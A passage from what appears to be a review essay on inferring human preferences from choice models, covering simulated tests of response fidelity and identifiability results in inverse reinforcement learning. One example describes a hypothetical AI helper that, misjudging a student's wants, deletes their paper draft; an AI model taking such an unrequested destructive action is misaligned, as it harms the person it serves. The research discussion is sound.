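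Binz and colleagues have softened their larger claims. Orr and colleagues note that the 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, while the published version makes the claim less strongly and only in its conclusion. In an interview with The New York Times (2025), Binz agreed that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". The team's stronger defense is its study of product ratings, in which Centaur's predictions helped them improve a simple rule, a use that doesn't require Centaur to resemble a mind.

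But it did have to predict those choices from information that a psychological theory should explain. If a modeller used one of these language models to improve a theory of patience, the language model would do especially well on choices it could predict from the experimenter's sequence of offers. The theory would then appear to be missing something about the person, and the modeller might add a term for a preference that nobody has.

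## Does a more accurate model respond to rewards as the chooser does?

Taking the rewards out of a model's input often makes its predictions only a little worse. Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, found this with 965 people playing a four-armed drifting bandit. An RNN that received the last four choices and their payoffs predicted 72.3% of the next choices correctly. A second network, trained on the choices alone, reached 69.9%, which was still better than a delta rule that used the payoffs (68.2%).

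These people may have cared about points, because the first network's predictions changed a great deal when Fintz and colleagues altered the payoffs. After four choices of option 1 in a row, the network gave option 1 a probability of 0.99 if the payoffs had risen from 20 to 80, and 0.11 if they had fallen from 80 to 20. The researchers invented these sequences, so nobody knows what the participants would have done. To check whether a model responds to rewards correctly, researchers need a chooser whose own response is known.

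Xie (2026), who had earlier co-written *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, simulated such choosers in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*. The study measured response fidelity, which is how closely changes in a model's choice probabilities match changes in the chooser's when the reward history changes. Value inference depends more on response fidelity than on accuracy, because how people's choices would change with the rewards shows what they want.

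### Players with a known mix of reward and habit

The first task is a four-armed bandit with 200 trials and payoffs that drift between 0 and 100 points. After each payoff, the simulated player updates the Q-value of the chosen option with a delta rule. It then gives each option a score:

score(a) = w × (Q_a − average Q)/c + (1 − w) × s × K_a

K_a is 1 for the option chosen on the last trial and 0 for the others. The sign s is +1 for half the players, who tend to repeat their last choice, and −1 for the other half, who tend to avoid it. The constant c, about 14.8, puts the Q-values on a similar scale to the habit. The weight w sets the balance between the two, from only the habit at 0 to only rewards at 1. The player takes the option with the highest score 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all four, so the top option has a probability of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025.

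Suppose a player who tends to repeat has just chosen B, and the Q-values are 60 for A, 52 for B and 44 for the other two. With w at 0.5, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.57, so the player will probably stay with B. With w at 0.7, A scores 0.47 and B scores 0.39, so the player will probably switch.

In the second task, the options are the 25 squares of a grid, and neighbouring squares give similar rewards. Each player makes 20 choices on each of eight grids. The player uses the rewards found so far to estimate the reward of every square, including untried ones, and also has a habit of choosing squares close to the last one. Here w mixes two sets of choice probabilities instead of two scores, so a given w doesn't mean the same thing in both tasks.

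Xie simulated players at seven values of w and fitted four separate models for each value. Three were neural networks: a GRU, a transformer, and Llama 3.1 70B, which was fine-tuned on the simulated choices much as Centaur was on human ones. The fourth was a delta rule with a softmax, with one learning rate and one inverse temperature for all players. Xie compared the models with the true generator, the program that had produced the choices, using each player's real settings.

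### Training without the rewards

Training a model without rewards shows how well it can predict choices from earlier choices alone. On the bandit with w = 1, Llama had an NLL of 0.392 when trained with rewards and 0.475 without them. Guessing would give 1.386, so Llama kept about 92% of its advantage over guessing without seeing rewards, even though these players had no habits and chose only by reward.

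As in human data, repeated choices of one option suggest that it has been giving high rewards. The networks trained without rewards also predicted better than four simple rules, such as assuming that players repeat their last choice at a fixed rate, so the networks had learned more than these rules. Xie leaves open whether they had in effect worked out the missing rewards.

### Swapping one player's rewards for another's

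The other test uses a model trained with rewards, leaves it as it is, and alters the rewards in its input:

1. Run the model through a test player's record and note the probabilities it gives to the next choice.
2. Keep all the player's choices, but replace each reward with the one that another player with the same w received on that trial.
3. Run the model through the altered record and note the new probabilities.
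4. Do the same with the true generator, and compare its change in probabilities with the model's.

The same second player supplies all the replacement rewards for a record. Xie repeated the procedure with 20 different pairings of players and calculated a response error:

response error = average of ½ Σ |Δp_model(a) − Δp_true(a)|

Δp(a) is the probability of option a after the swap minus its probability before. The error is half the sum, over all options, of the absolute difference between the model's Δp(a) and the generator's, averaged over trials, players and pairings. An error of zero means the model's probabilities always change exactly as the generator's do.

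For example, suppose the swap makes B the best option instead of A, and the generator moves a probability of 0.9 from A to B. If a model moves only 0.3 from A to B, its error on that trial is ½(0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. A model that doesn't respond at all has an error of 0.9, and so does one that moves 0.9 from A to C.

### The best predictors respond too little

The table gives the results for the bandit with w at 1, on the last 50 trials of 250 test players.

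| Model | NLL | Typical probability given to the player's choice | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True generator | 0.356 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Llama | 0.392 | 0.68 | 0.539 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.66 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.63 | 0.592 |
| Delta rule | 0.556 | 0.57 | 0.407 |

The delta rule predicts worst and has the smallest response error. Llama predicts almost as well as the true generator, but its probabilities change far less than the generator's when the rewards change. The swap raised the generator's NLL by 2.067, to a level much worse than guessing, because the wrong rewards led it to assign high probabilities to the wrong options. It raised the GRU's NLL by 0.458, Llama's by 0.194 and the transformer's by only 0.084.

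With the wrong rewards, Llama's NLL was 0.586, still less than half the NLL for guessing. These players paid attention only to rewards, but a researcher relying only on Llama might conclude that rewards mattered little to them.

Response errors of 0.4 to 0.6 can be compared with the error of a model that ignores the swap, which the generator's figures let us estimate. When the swap changes which option the generator favours, its NLL rises by about 3.25 on average, so an overall rise of 2.067 means that this happened on roughly 64% of trials. A model that ignored the swap would have an error of 0.9 on those trials and none on the rest, or about 0.57 overall. Llama did hardly better than this baseline, and the transformer did slightly worse. Even the delta rule's error was less than a third below the baseline.

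The networks probably respond so little because they can use both the player's recent choices and the rewards to predict which option the player values. In an ordinary record the two agree, so a network can predict well by relying mainly on the choices. After a swap they conflict, and a network that has learned to rely on choices will barely change its prediction. A delta rule can't rely on choices this way, because a choice only determines which Q-value the next reward will update.

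The networks might also use the altered record as evidence about the player. Katahira (2025), in *Excessive Flexibility?*, simulated 100 learners, half with a learning rate of 0.1 and half with 0.9. After about 20 trials, a GRU had adjusted its predictions to each kind of learner. It predicted better than the correct learning rule with a single learning rate for everyone, but not better than the same rule fitted to each learner. In a swapped record, a player may keep choosing an option that keeps giving poor rewards. A network that adapts to individuals could then give rewards less weight for that player, while the true generator's settings stay fixed. Some of the response error might therefore come from reasonable adaptation to an unusual record, although no player in the training data for w = 1 ignored rewards.

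The softmax is a likelier cause of the delta rule's poor NLL than Xie's use of one learning rate for all players. The softmax predicts nearly random choice whenever two values are close, but these players took the better option 92.5% of the time, no matter how small its lead. Katahira's result suggests the shared learning rate as a reason, but most of these players had rates between about 0.1 and 0.4, and in Katahira's simulations the GRU gained from telling two groups apart only when their rates differed by about 0.4.

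### A task where the ranking reverses

On the grid, Llama did better than the delta rule on both measures. With w at 1, its NLL was 1.946, compared with 2.182 for the delta rule and 1.841 for the true generator. Its response error was 0.368, compared with 0.487 for the delta rule. Llama also had the smaller response error at every other weight above zero.

The delta rule does badly here because it learns about one square at a time. When a square gives a high reward, the simulated player also becomes more interested in the squares around it, but the delta rule raises only the value of that square. With only 20 choices, it learns nothing about most of the 25 squares. On the bandit, the delta rule updates its values the same way the players do, which may be why its response to the swap was closer to theirs there.

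Llama still responded too weakly to rewards. The swap raised its NLL by 0.715, about half the generator's increase of 1.504. The GRU's NLL rose by 0.429 and the transformer's by 0.015, so the transformer made almost no use of which rewards the player had received.

A model can therefore be accurate and still respond very little to rewards that fully determine the chooser's behaviour. But accuracy and response fidelity don't always trade off, since Llama was ahead on both in one task, though on only one in the other. Xie concludes that researchers have to measure the two separately.

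### How far the results carry over

The delta rule's advantage on the bandit might depend on its resemblance to the simulated players, so Xie also used neural networks as the players. In one version, the player was a GRU trained on earlier simulated choices and then given a new, random output layer. A fresh GRU fitted to these players predicted them better than the delta rule did in all 21 conditions, but had the smaller response error in only 12. However, these players barely reacted to rewards. Even when they relied on rewards as much as the design allowed, a swap raised their own NLL by just 0.043, so the models had little response to reproduce.

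How the rewards are altered also matters. In a separate set of bandit players with w at 1, swapping rewards raised the true generator's NLL by 2.060, while setting every reward to 50 raised it by 1.043, so neither figure can be taken as the definitive measure of how important reward was to these players. Deleting the rewards from the transformer's input raised its NLL by 0.257 when w was 0, even though those players took no account of rewards. Deletion also shifts everything that follows to a different position in the sequence, which may explain the increase. The size of a loss in accuracy therefore doesn't prove whether the chooser depends on rewards. Oh and Gobet had no known chooser to compare with when they masked stimuli and feedback, so they couldn't tell whether the losses they found came from the chooser's dependence on that information or from the model's response to altered input.

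All of these tests replay a fixed record. A real player who received different rewards would soon make different choices, which would again change the rewards. The reversal test in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* included a live change, and Centaur adapted to it only weakly despite predicting well. A model can also perform a task well but predict people's choices poorly. In *CogJev* (2026), the open language model that was most accurate when doing one task itself predicted people's choices worse than uniform guessing did.

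Xie trained Llama only once in each condition, and the GRU and transformer three times each, so another Llama run might give somewhat different errors. Unlike Centaur, this Llama had learned only one task, and the results are not direct evidence about Centaur or about people. But they are a counterexample to the argument that if a model hardly needs the rewards to predict people's choices, those people hardly used the rewards.

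The model that came closest to the right response was given the players' own equations and had to estimate only their parameters. On the grid, Xie fitted it to each player's first six maps. Its NLL on the last two was 1.852, almost the same as the true generator's. Swapping rewards raised its NLL by 1.444, compared with 1.504 for the generator. Nobody has the right equations for real people. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) instead built a network with separate outputs for beliefs and desires. Changing its estimate of a simulated pedestrian's desires shifted the predicted destination sensibly, but they had trained it on the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires, which no dataset of real behaviour contains.

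Even with the right equations, a good response to rewards doesn't establish how much a player relies on them. When Xie fitted the bandit players' equations to 150 choices from each player, more than 85% of players at every weight had several combinations of settings that fitted exactly equally well. The values of w that fitted nearly as well as the best one spanned 0.44 on average for players with a true w of 0.1, compared with 0.07 for players who chose only by reward.

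## Can preferences be read from a model that has no reward term?

Xie often couldn't tell how much a simulated player relied on rewards, even when fitting the equations that generated the player's choices. To see how this can happen, suppose someone chooses between A and B, and every choice earns a reward of 1. A modeller keeps a value trace and a habit trace for each option. When the person chooses an option, its value trace moves halfway towards the reward, and its habit trace moves halfway towards 1 whatever the outcome. When they don't choose it, both traces halve. (Ger and colleagues use a habit model of this form.) The two traces are identical as long as every choice earns that reward.

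Suppose one person is driven only by value and another only by habit. The softmax multiplies the relevant trace by 3 for both. Each person chooses A twice, so the trace for A rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, while the trace for B stays at 0. Each will choose A again with probability 1/(1 + e^−2.25), or 0.905. Then the rewards stop, and both happen to choose A twice more.

| | Value trace for A | Habit trace for A | P(A), value-driven person | P(A), habit-driven person |
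|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two rewarded choices of A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| After two more choices of A, unrewarded | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

A network fitted only to the rewarded choices could predict both people as well as possible, but nobody could tell from it which person it described. Any mixture of the two traces whose weights sum to 3 makes the same predictions for those choices. That includes a weight of −1 on value and 4 on habit, which would describe someone who slightly dislikes the reward but has a strong habit. The network will still return a probability for an unrewarded trial, but that probability will depend on how the network happens to extrapolate, because its training data contained no such trials.

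### A classical reward term is an assumption too

A classical model has a reward term only because the modeller put it there. A delta rule that lets unchosen values decay would fit the habit-driven person's rewarded choices perfectly and give option A a Q-value of 0.75, even though that person doesn't respond to rewards.

This could be happening in real experiments. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) analysed seven datasets with 594 people in total. In six of them, people learned by trial and error which of three buttons was correct for each picture in a set of up to six. Each picture had two wrong buttons, so someone who learns from being told "incorrect" should avoid the one they have already tried, and any new mistake is more likely to be the other one. People did this when there were few pictures. But in four of the five datasets with sets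 of six, they no longer avoided their past mistakes when learning six pictures.

The usual model for this task combines a fast but limited working memory with a slow delta rule. Collins found that the model fitted better if the slow part treated "incorrect" as a reward of 1, the same as "correct". The slow part then only tracks how often the person has chosen each button for each picture, which makes it a habit trace. It can't learn the right answers by itself, but working memory steers people towards correct choices, and the habit trace strengthens whatever they choose most. When Collins simulated this combination on a two-armed bandit, the habit trace came to favour the better option much as a value learner would.

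It makes more sense not to treat the reward value of 1 for "incorrect" as an actual reward. That would mean people like being wrong as much as being right, but they clearly try to be right when there are few pictures to remember. However, this judgement relies on what we already believe about people's goals.

Collins can't rule out that value learning also plays a part. A model with working memory, value learning and habit fitted worse but could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and an untested kind of reinforcement learning might explain it too. Still, other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* examines why people keep approaching an avatar that is hard to win over. Perseveration explained their choices better than the idea that they learn more from the avatar's friendly reactions than from its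 unfriendly ones, which would keep its value high.

A suitable experiment can distinguish value from habit using people's choices. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reports correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 between simulated players' parameters and the estimates recovered from their choices. But this test assumes that the players follow the fitted model, and real people may not.

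### Splitting a policy in two

We couldn't read a person's preferences from a network even if it predicted every choice they would make in every possible situation. A choice model is a policy, a rule that maps situations to choices. To find the preferences, we would have to split the policy into a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into choices with whatever biases the person has.

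Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the policy alone does not constrain the reward function. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π whenever p(R) = π. Any R can satisfy this condition, because the planner could ignore R and always produce π.

The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's splits to a person who tries to earn points in a bandit task but sometimes repeats a bad choice out of habit. It also shows what a helper who believed each split would do.

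| Split | What the person wants | How the person decides | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Points | Learns from payoffs, with some bad habits | Point out the best option |
| Fully rational | To make exactly these choices, including the bad ones | Always does what they want | Leave the person alone |
| Anti-rational | To avoid exactly these choices | Always does what they least want | Prevent the usual choice |
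| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Nothing |
| Sensible with the sign flipped | To lose points | Gets everything backwards | Point out the worst option |

All five splits predict the same choices, so they have the same NLL on any dataset. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that, without further assumptions, we can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal perfectly from someone who has the opposite goal and fails at it perfectly.

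In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines having a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thinks that using this table to work out what the person wants is still a wide open problem. Asking the person wouldn't help, since the table already includes every answer they would give. An AI with a perfectly accurate model of someone could take us "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, it would have to know which of their choices were mistakes, which it can't learn just by predicting those choices accurately.

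### Why not choose the simplest split?

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a split's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both its planner and its reward function.

A program for the sensible split can produce the policy by applying its planner to its reward function, and a few more instructions turn the policy into one of the odd splits. For the indifferent split, the planner always returns the policy, and the reward is zero everywhere. For the fully rational split, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy would choose and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the option with the highest reward. So these splits are at most slightly more complex than the sensible one. Flipping the sign of the sensible split takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for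 the reward function. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't solve the problem.

They also argue that the sensible split is probably more complex than the odd ones, because it has to specify exactly where the person goes wrong. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible split has to include how much of each price is due to bias, while the fully rational split has no biases to describe.

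Armstrong and Mindermann offer this weaker part of the argument only as a conjecture. The odd splits all contain the policy, so they can't be much simpler than the simplest program that generates it. If that program works by pursuing goals imperfectly, the sensible split could be the simplest. But it would be simpler by only a few instructions, and the choice of programming language could reverse the result. Excluding specific odd splits doesn't help much, because one can combine them, for example by treating the person as indifferent in some situations and fully rational in others.

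### Rewards remain ambiguous even with a known planner

Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids the problem by assuming a planner. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed a perfectly rational planner and found that many different reward functions still explained the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that gives every outcome the same value makes any choice rational. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but not evidence about the person.

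A noisy chooser is more informative, because how often someone picks an option indicates how strongly they prefer it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains unknown in this case. They assume that we know the person's policy π, their amount of noise λ, their discount factor γ (how much they care about later rewards) and where each action leads. Every reward function that fits then has the form

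r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the states that a can lead to)

where s is the current state, a is the action, and v can assign any number to each state. In a bandit task with only one state, this leaves a single unknown constant, so the choices do reveal how much better one option is than another. With more states, there are more unknowns.

Suppose someone on holiday takes the coast road to one town 80% of the time and the inland road to another 20%. With a noise of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the coast road might be worth 1.39 more than the inland road, with both towns equally good. Or the roads might be equally pleasant, with the coastal town worth 1.54 more than the inland one. The person's choices within each town can't distinguish these explanations, because they only reveal preferences among the things to do there.

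A change in the environment can show how much a person's preference depends on the road and how much on the town it leads to. If roadworks make each road lead to the other town, and the person now takes each road half the time, then the road and the town must have contributed equally to the original preference. Cao and colleagues prove that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, is enough to recover the rewards up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the similar case of several people who want the same things but face different environments or discount the future differently.

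We can infer preferences this way only if we know the planner. Someone who wanted the opposite and always chose wrongly would react to the roadworks in the same way. The remaining ambiguity also depends on which planner we assume, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyzes it for choosers who discount the future non-exponentially, as people seem to. The ambiguity matters much less if the aim is only to imitate someone, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out.

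Classical learning models, like the hybrid ones, can't separate how much a person cares about points from how consistently they choose. van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, show why by adding a parameter for what each point is worth to the person. If we call it κ, the delta rule becomes

Q ← Q + α(κr − Q)

If the Q-values start at zero, scaling the reward by κ makes each of them κ times as large. The softmax then multiplies them by the inverse temperature β, so β and κ affect choices only through their product, βκ. (Van Maanen and Miletić write this as a ratio, but substituting the scaled values gives a product.) The learning rate isn't affected. If one group of patients has a lower fitted inverse temperature than another, those patients may just care less about the reward.

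Curiosity causes a related problem. In one model in *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, a person's desire for information changes from trial to trial, while in another the inverse temperature changes instead. Suppose two options have expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and a person whose inverse temperature was 5 now favours the better one less than those numbers predict. They may be curious about the other option, or their inverse temperature may have dropped. Both models can freely adjust these parameters to improve their fit, so according to the paper it is essentially impossible to tell from the fit which is right.

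### What could settle the question

Inferring preferences also requires assumptions about the chooser. For example, if we assume that people prefer more points to fewer, we can reject the sign-flipped split. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that people must already share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* adds that we attribute preferences in this sense to satisfy them, rather than to predict behaviour. Better predictive accuracy can't help us choose between assumptions that lead to the same predictions, although researchers have tried to replace some assumptions with learned models of bias.

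Flexible models are more useful when researchers know the rewards in some tasks and want to infer them in others. If we accept that people want points in a bandit task, a network can learn the rule they use to turn points into choices without researchers having to guess it. The separate reward path in Eckstein and colleagues' Memory-ANN makes this rule easier to inspect. To infer rewards in a new task, researchers then have to assume that people decide in the same way there.

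They also have to be right about the known rewards. In one of Collins's datasets, 30 people earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one in half the blocks, and got 0 for a correct answer and lost 1 point for an incorrect one in the other half. They behaved the same way in both, so 0 acted as a failure in the first kind of block and a success in the second. A model that had learned from the first kind to treat 0 as a failure would have been wrong about the second.

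Experimenters can also change the rewards, as in the opening example, where the rewards stopped. A network fitted to choices under varied rewards can estimate how a person reacts to such a change without assuming a particular learning rule. Researchers would still have to check the network's response fidelity, because accurate predictions don't guarantee it.

Devaluation changes the value of an outcome, not how often it occurs. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter lets it eat until it no longer wants that food, then gives it access to the lever again but provides no food. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes how extensively trained animals often keep pressing. A choice model fitted to these presses could make it look as if the animal still wanted the food.

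This persistence doesn't distinguish the value trace from the habit trace, though. The value trace stores past rewards and adjusts only after new outcomes, so, like the habit trace, it doesn't change when the animal loses its appetite. Devaluation tests whether behaviour follows current wants, while withholding rewards tests whether it depends on past rewards or only on repetition. An animal or person may also persist simply because the outcome hasn't lost enough of its value. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments on actions triggered by cues and found that weak devaluation left them unaffected, while strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them.

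Evidence other than choices, such as response times, could also help. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* found that people performed practised sequences of actions faster and with fewer errors, and its modelling suggests that these habits grew through repetition alone. A flexible network can easily learn to predict response times along with choices. However, van Maanen and Miletić show that the common models of response times have a version of the scale problem too, so response times won't necessarily reveal how much someone cares about a reward.

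Brain recordings might separate habit from value more directly. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* cites evidence that dopamine in one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, signals how unexpected an action was rather than how unexpected a reward was. This kind of error signal would update a habit trace. But brain data can mislead too. In simulations, *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach* found that if a model ignores differences in how much people care about outcomes, people can appear to differ in how their brains encode prediction errors even when their brains encode them the same way.

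Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate what we could learn by looking inside the chooser. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. If we could read Alice's program, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. We would still need to know that the program's variables meant what their names suggested.

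In practice, we could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. But we couldn't find the answer by examining a network fitted only to hands like this one. If both versions of Alice make the same choices in those hands, the same network fits them both.

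## What happens to inferred rewards when the model of the chooser is wrong or learned?

An observer who infers what someone wants from a wrong model of how that person plans will mistake errors and habits for preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but an observer who assumes that the student overvalues short-term pleasures might conclude that they enjoy writing through the night. An AI trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

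### How accurate does the planner have to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied an observer who picks the reward that gives the assumed planner the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the person's choices. They measured the planner's error by the KL divergence between its choice probabilities and the person's, calculated with the true reward. On average, this divergence equals the planner's NLL minus the noise ceiling, which is the same gap that researchers try to close when they build better choice models for tasks with known rewards.

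A small gap doesn't guarantee an accurate reward. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, a person can choose any number from 0 to 1. They prefer low numbers but greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that they rarely choose from it, which keeps the gap small. But if the observer sees them choose exactly 1, the observer wrongly concludes that they prefer high numbers. Hong and colleagues prove that a person with such a quirk exists for any set of observed choices from a continuous range, but they consider this unlikely in practice because the quirk has to fall exactly on the choices that the observer happened to see.

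Under stricter conditions, they prove that a better planner does limit the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ 2k/c

Here k is the gap, and c measures how sharply the planner's predictions depend on the reward. In the simplest case, with unlimited data, the true reward gives the planner an NLL k above the noise ceiling. The observer may find another reward with a lower NLL, but no reward can bring it below the ceiling, so the improvement is at most k. If the NLL curve is bowl-shaped with curvature at least c, a reward at distance d from the bottom has an NLL at least cd²/2 above the minimum. For the true reward, this excess is at most k, so cd²/2 is at most k, which gives the formula.

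If k is 0.02 and c is 1, the inferred reward is typically off by no more than 0.2. If c is 0.01, the limit rises to 2. A planner that predicts well but hardly responds to reward has a very small c, so its predictive accuracy guarantees little about the accuracy of the inferred reward. The transformer in Xie's bandit simulations would probably have this problem, because its predictions barely changed when Xie swapped the rewards.

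The curve also has to be a single bowl, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it isn't. Going up is the best move if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone go up fits both a low reward and a high one.

In tests in small grid worlds, simulated people could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer, less valuable square. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others cared too little about the future. The observer assumed that they were noisily rational. The error in the inferred reward stayed small when the observer's model was close to their actual behavior. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There the observer had to infer the pad's position from the behavior of simulated pilots, including some who were still learning to fly.

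Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these flights and treated its behavior as the true human behavior. They gave the observer a planner that followed this network on some moves and flew almost perfectly on the rest. As the share of human-like moves increased, the observer inferred the pad's position more accurately.

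This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The observer had to infer only one number, and its planner improved by copying more of the right answer. A real choice model, by contrast, may get better at predicting habits without getting better at predicting how people respond to reward.

### Small mistakes with large effects

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a stronger guarantee, one that holds whatever the person's true reward is. Assuming unlimited data, they worked out which mistakes an observer can make about how the person chooses without being misled about the reward.

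An observer who assumes perfect rationality may infer the wrong rewards if the person departs from it at all. One who assumes a softmax over long-run values will still identify the best course of action if the person's most likely choice in every situation is the best one, even if the other probabilities don't follow a softmax. A strong habit can break this condition, because the person may usually repeat an option that is no longer the best. To rank all courses of action correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the inverse temperature.

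Neither observer has a guarantee if they are wrong about the person's discount factor or about where actions lead. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor may not give nearly correct results, though Skalse and Abate initially presumed it would. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all courses of action identically, to 1. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which they describe the rewards as nearly unrelated.

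For example, suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.90 doesn't care whether they pass through a certain room. An observer who assumes 0.91 could explain this by a reward of 910 for entering and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving one step later, since 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. But at the person's real discount factor, the penalty is worth only 900 on entry, so passing through the room has a net value of 10, which could outweigh everything the person actually cares about.

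Few people would propose such a reward, and Skalse and Abate accept that excluding implausible rewards in advance might restore some guarantees. But the observer would have to be sure that the true reward wasn't among those excluded. The problem also doesn't arise in a simple bandit task, where every choice leads back to the same situation.

Another of Skalse and Abate's results, which does apply to bandits, is that a tiny error in the choice probabilities can reverse the preference inferred for a standard softmax planner. With an inverse temperature of 1, a 50.1% chance of choosing A implies that A is worth 0.004 more than B, while a 49.9% chance implies that B is worth 0.004 more. Their measure puts these two rewards as far apart as possible because it ignores the rewards' size. The mistake hardly matters if the person is almost indifferent, but it does matter if they care a lot and choose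 erratically.

Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' measure of error because it would treat the two rewards in this example as nearly identical. They also object to the assumption that the data single out one reward. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. Their result is most useful when an experimenter has narrowed the question to a few numbers, such as how much someone values each of two snacks. Skalse and Abate's results are more relevant to an AI that watches someone's daily life and has to consider almost any goal. They don't expect anyone to build a fully accurate model of the chooser in such settings, because it would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

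### When a bias reveals what someone wants

A person's biases can make their reward easier to infer if the observer knows what those biases are. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They gave an observer the correct planner for each person and measured the probability the observer assigned to the true reward.

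In small random environments, every type of bias but one, at some strength, improved reward inference compared with perfect rationality. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Bias can help because a rational person may act the same way under many rewards, while a biased person's actions may differ between them. Random choice can also help, since in some cases the reward can be inferred exactly from noisy choice probabilities but not at all from perfectly rational choices.

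Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. Each driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane in much the same way under all four rewards, but those who planned only three or five steps ahead tried to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss for the true reward | Typical probability given to the true reward |
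|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 |

With four possible rewards, guessing gives a probability of 0.25, so the observer learned almost nothing from the drivers who planned furthest ahead.

The advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the observer assumed noisy rationality instead, they would often have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because they can't see the larger one further away. The observer concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same.

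The observer doesn't always need the exact planner. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength. This favours models that have the right structure, even if their parameters are off. It doesn't show what structure real people have, because Chan and colleagues simulated all their choosers. They point out that such a test is hard to run on people, because researchers would first have to know what each person really wants.

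### Learning the planner from data

If we don't know which biases people have, we could train a neural network to model how they plan, as Shah and colleagues tried. An unconstrained planner can make any reward fit a person's choices, so they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks and added one of two further assumptions.

One assumption is that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks. The network first learns how the person plans in those tasks. The researchers then freeze the network and, for each new task, adjust the rewards until its predicted moves match the person's. The other assumption is that the person is close to rational. Here the network first learns to imitate simulated rational players. Training then adjusts the network and the unknown rewards together, so the network starts out planning rationally and changes only as needed to fit the data.

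Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of player in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, where seven of the squares had positive or negative rewards. Six kinds had no added noise: one rational, one short-sighted, one overconfident, one underconfident, and two prone to temptation by nearby rewards. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method received 8,000 examples of a player's behaviour, and in the version with some known rewards, 7,000 of the examples included them.

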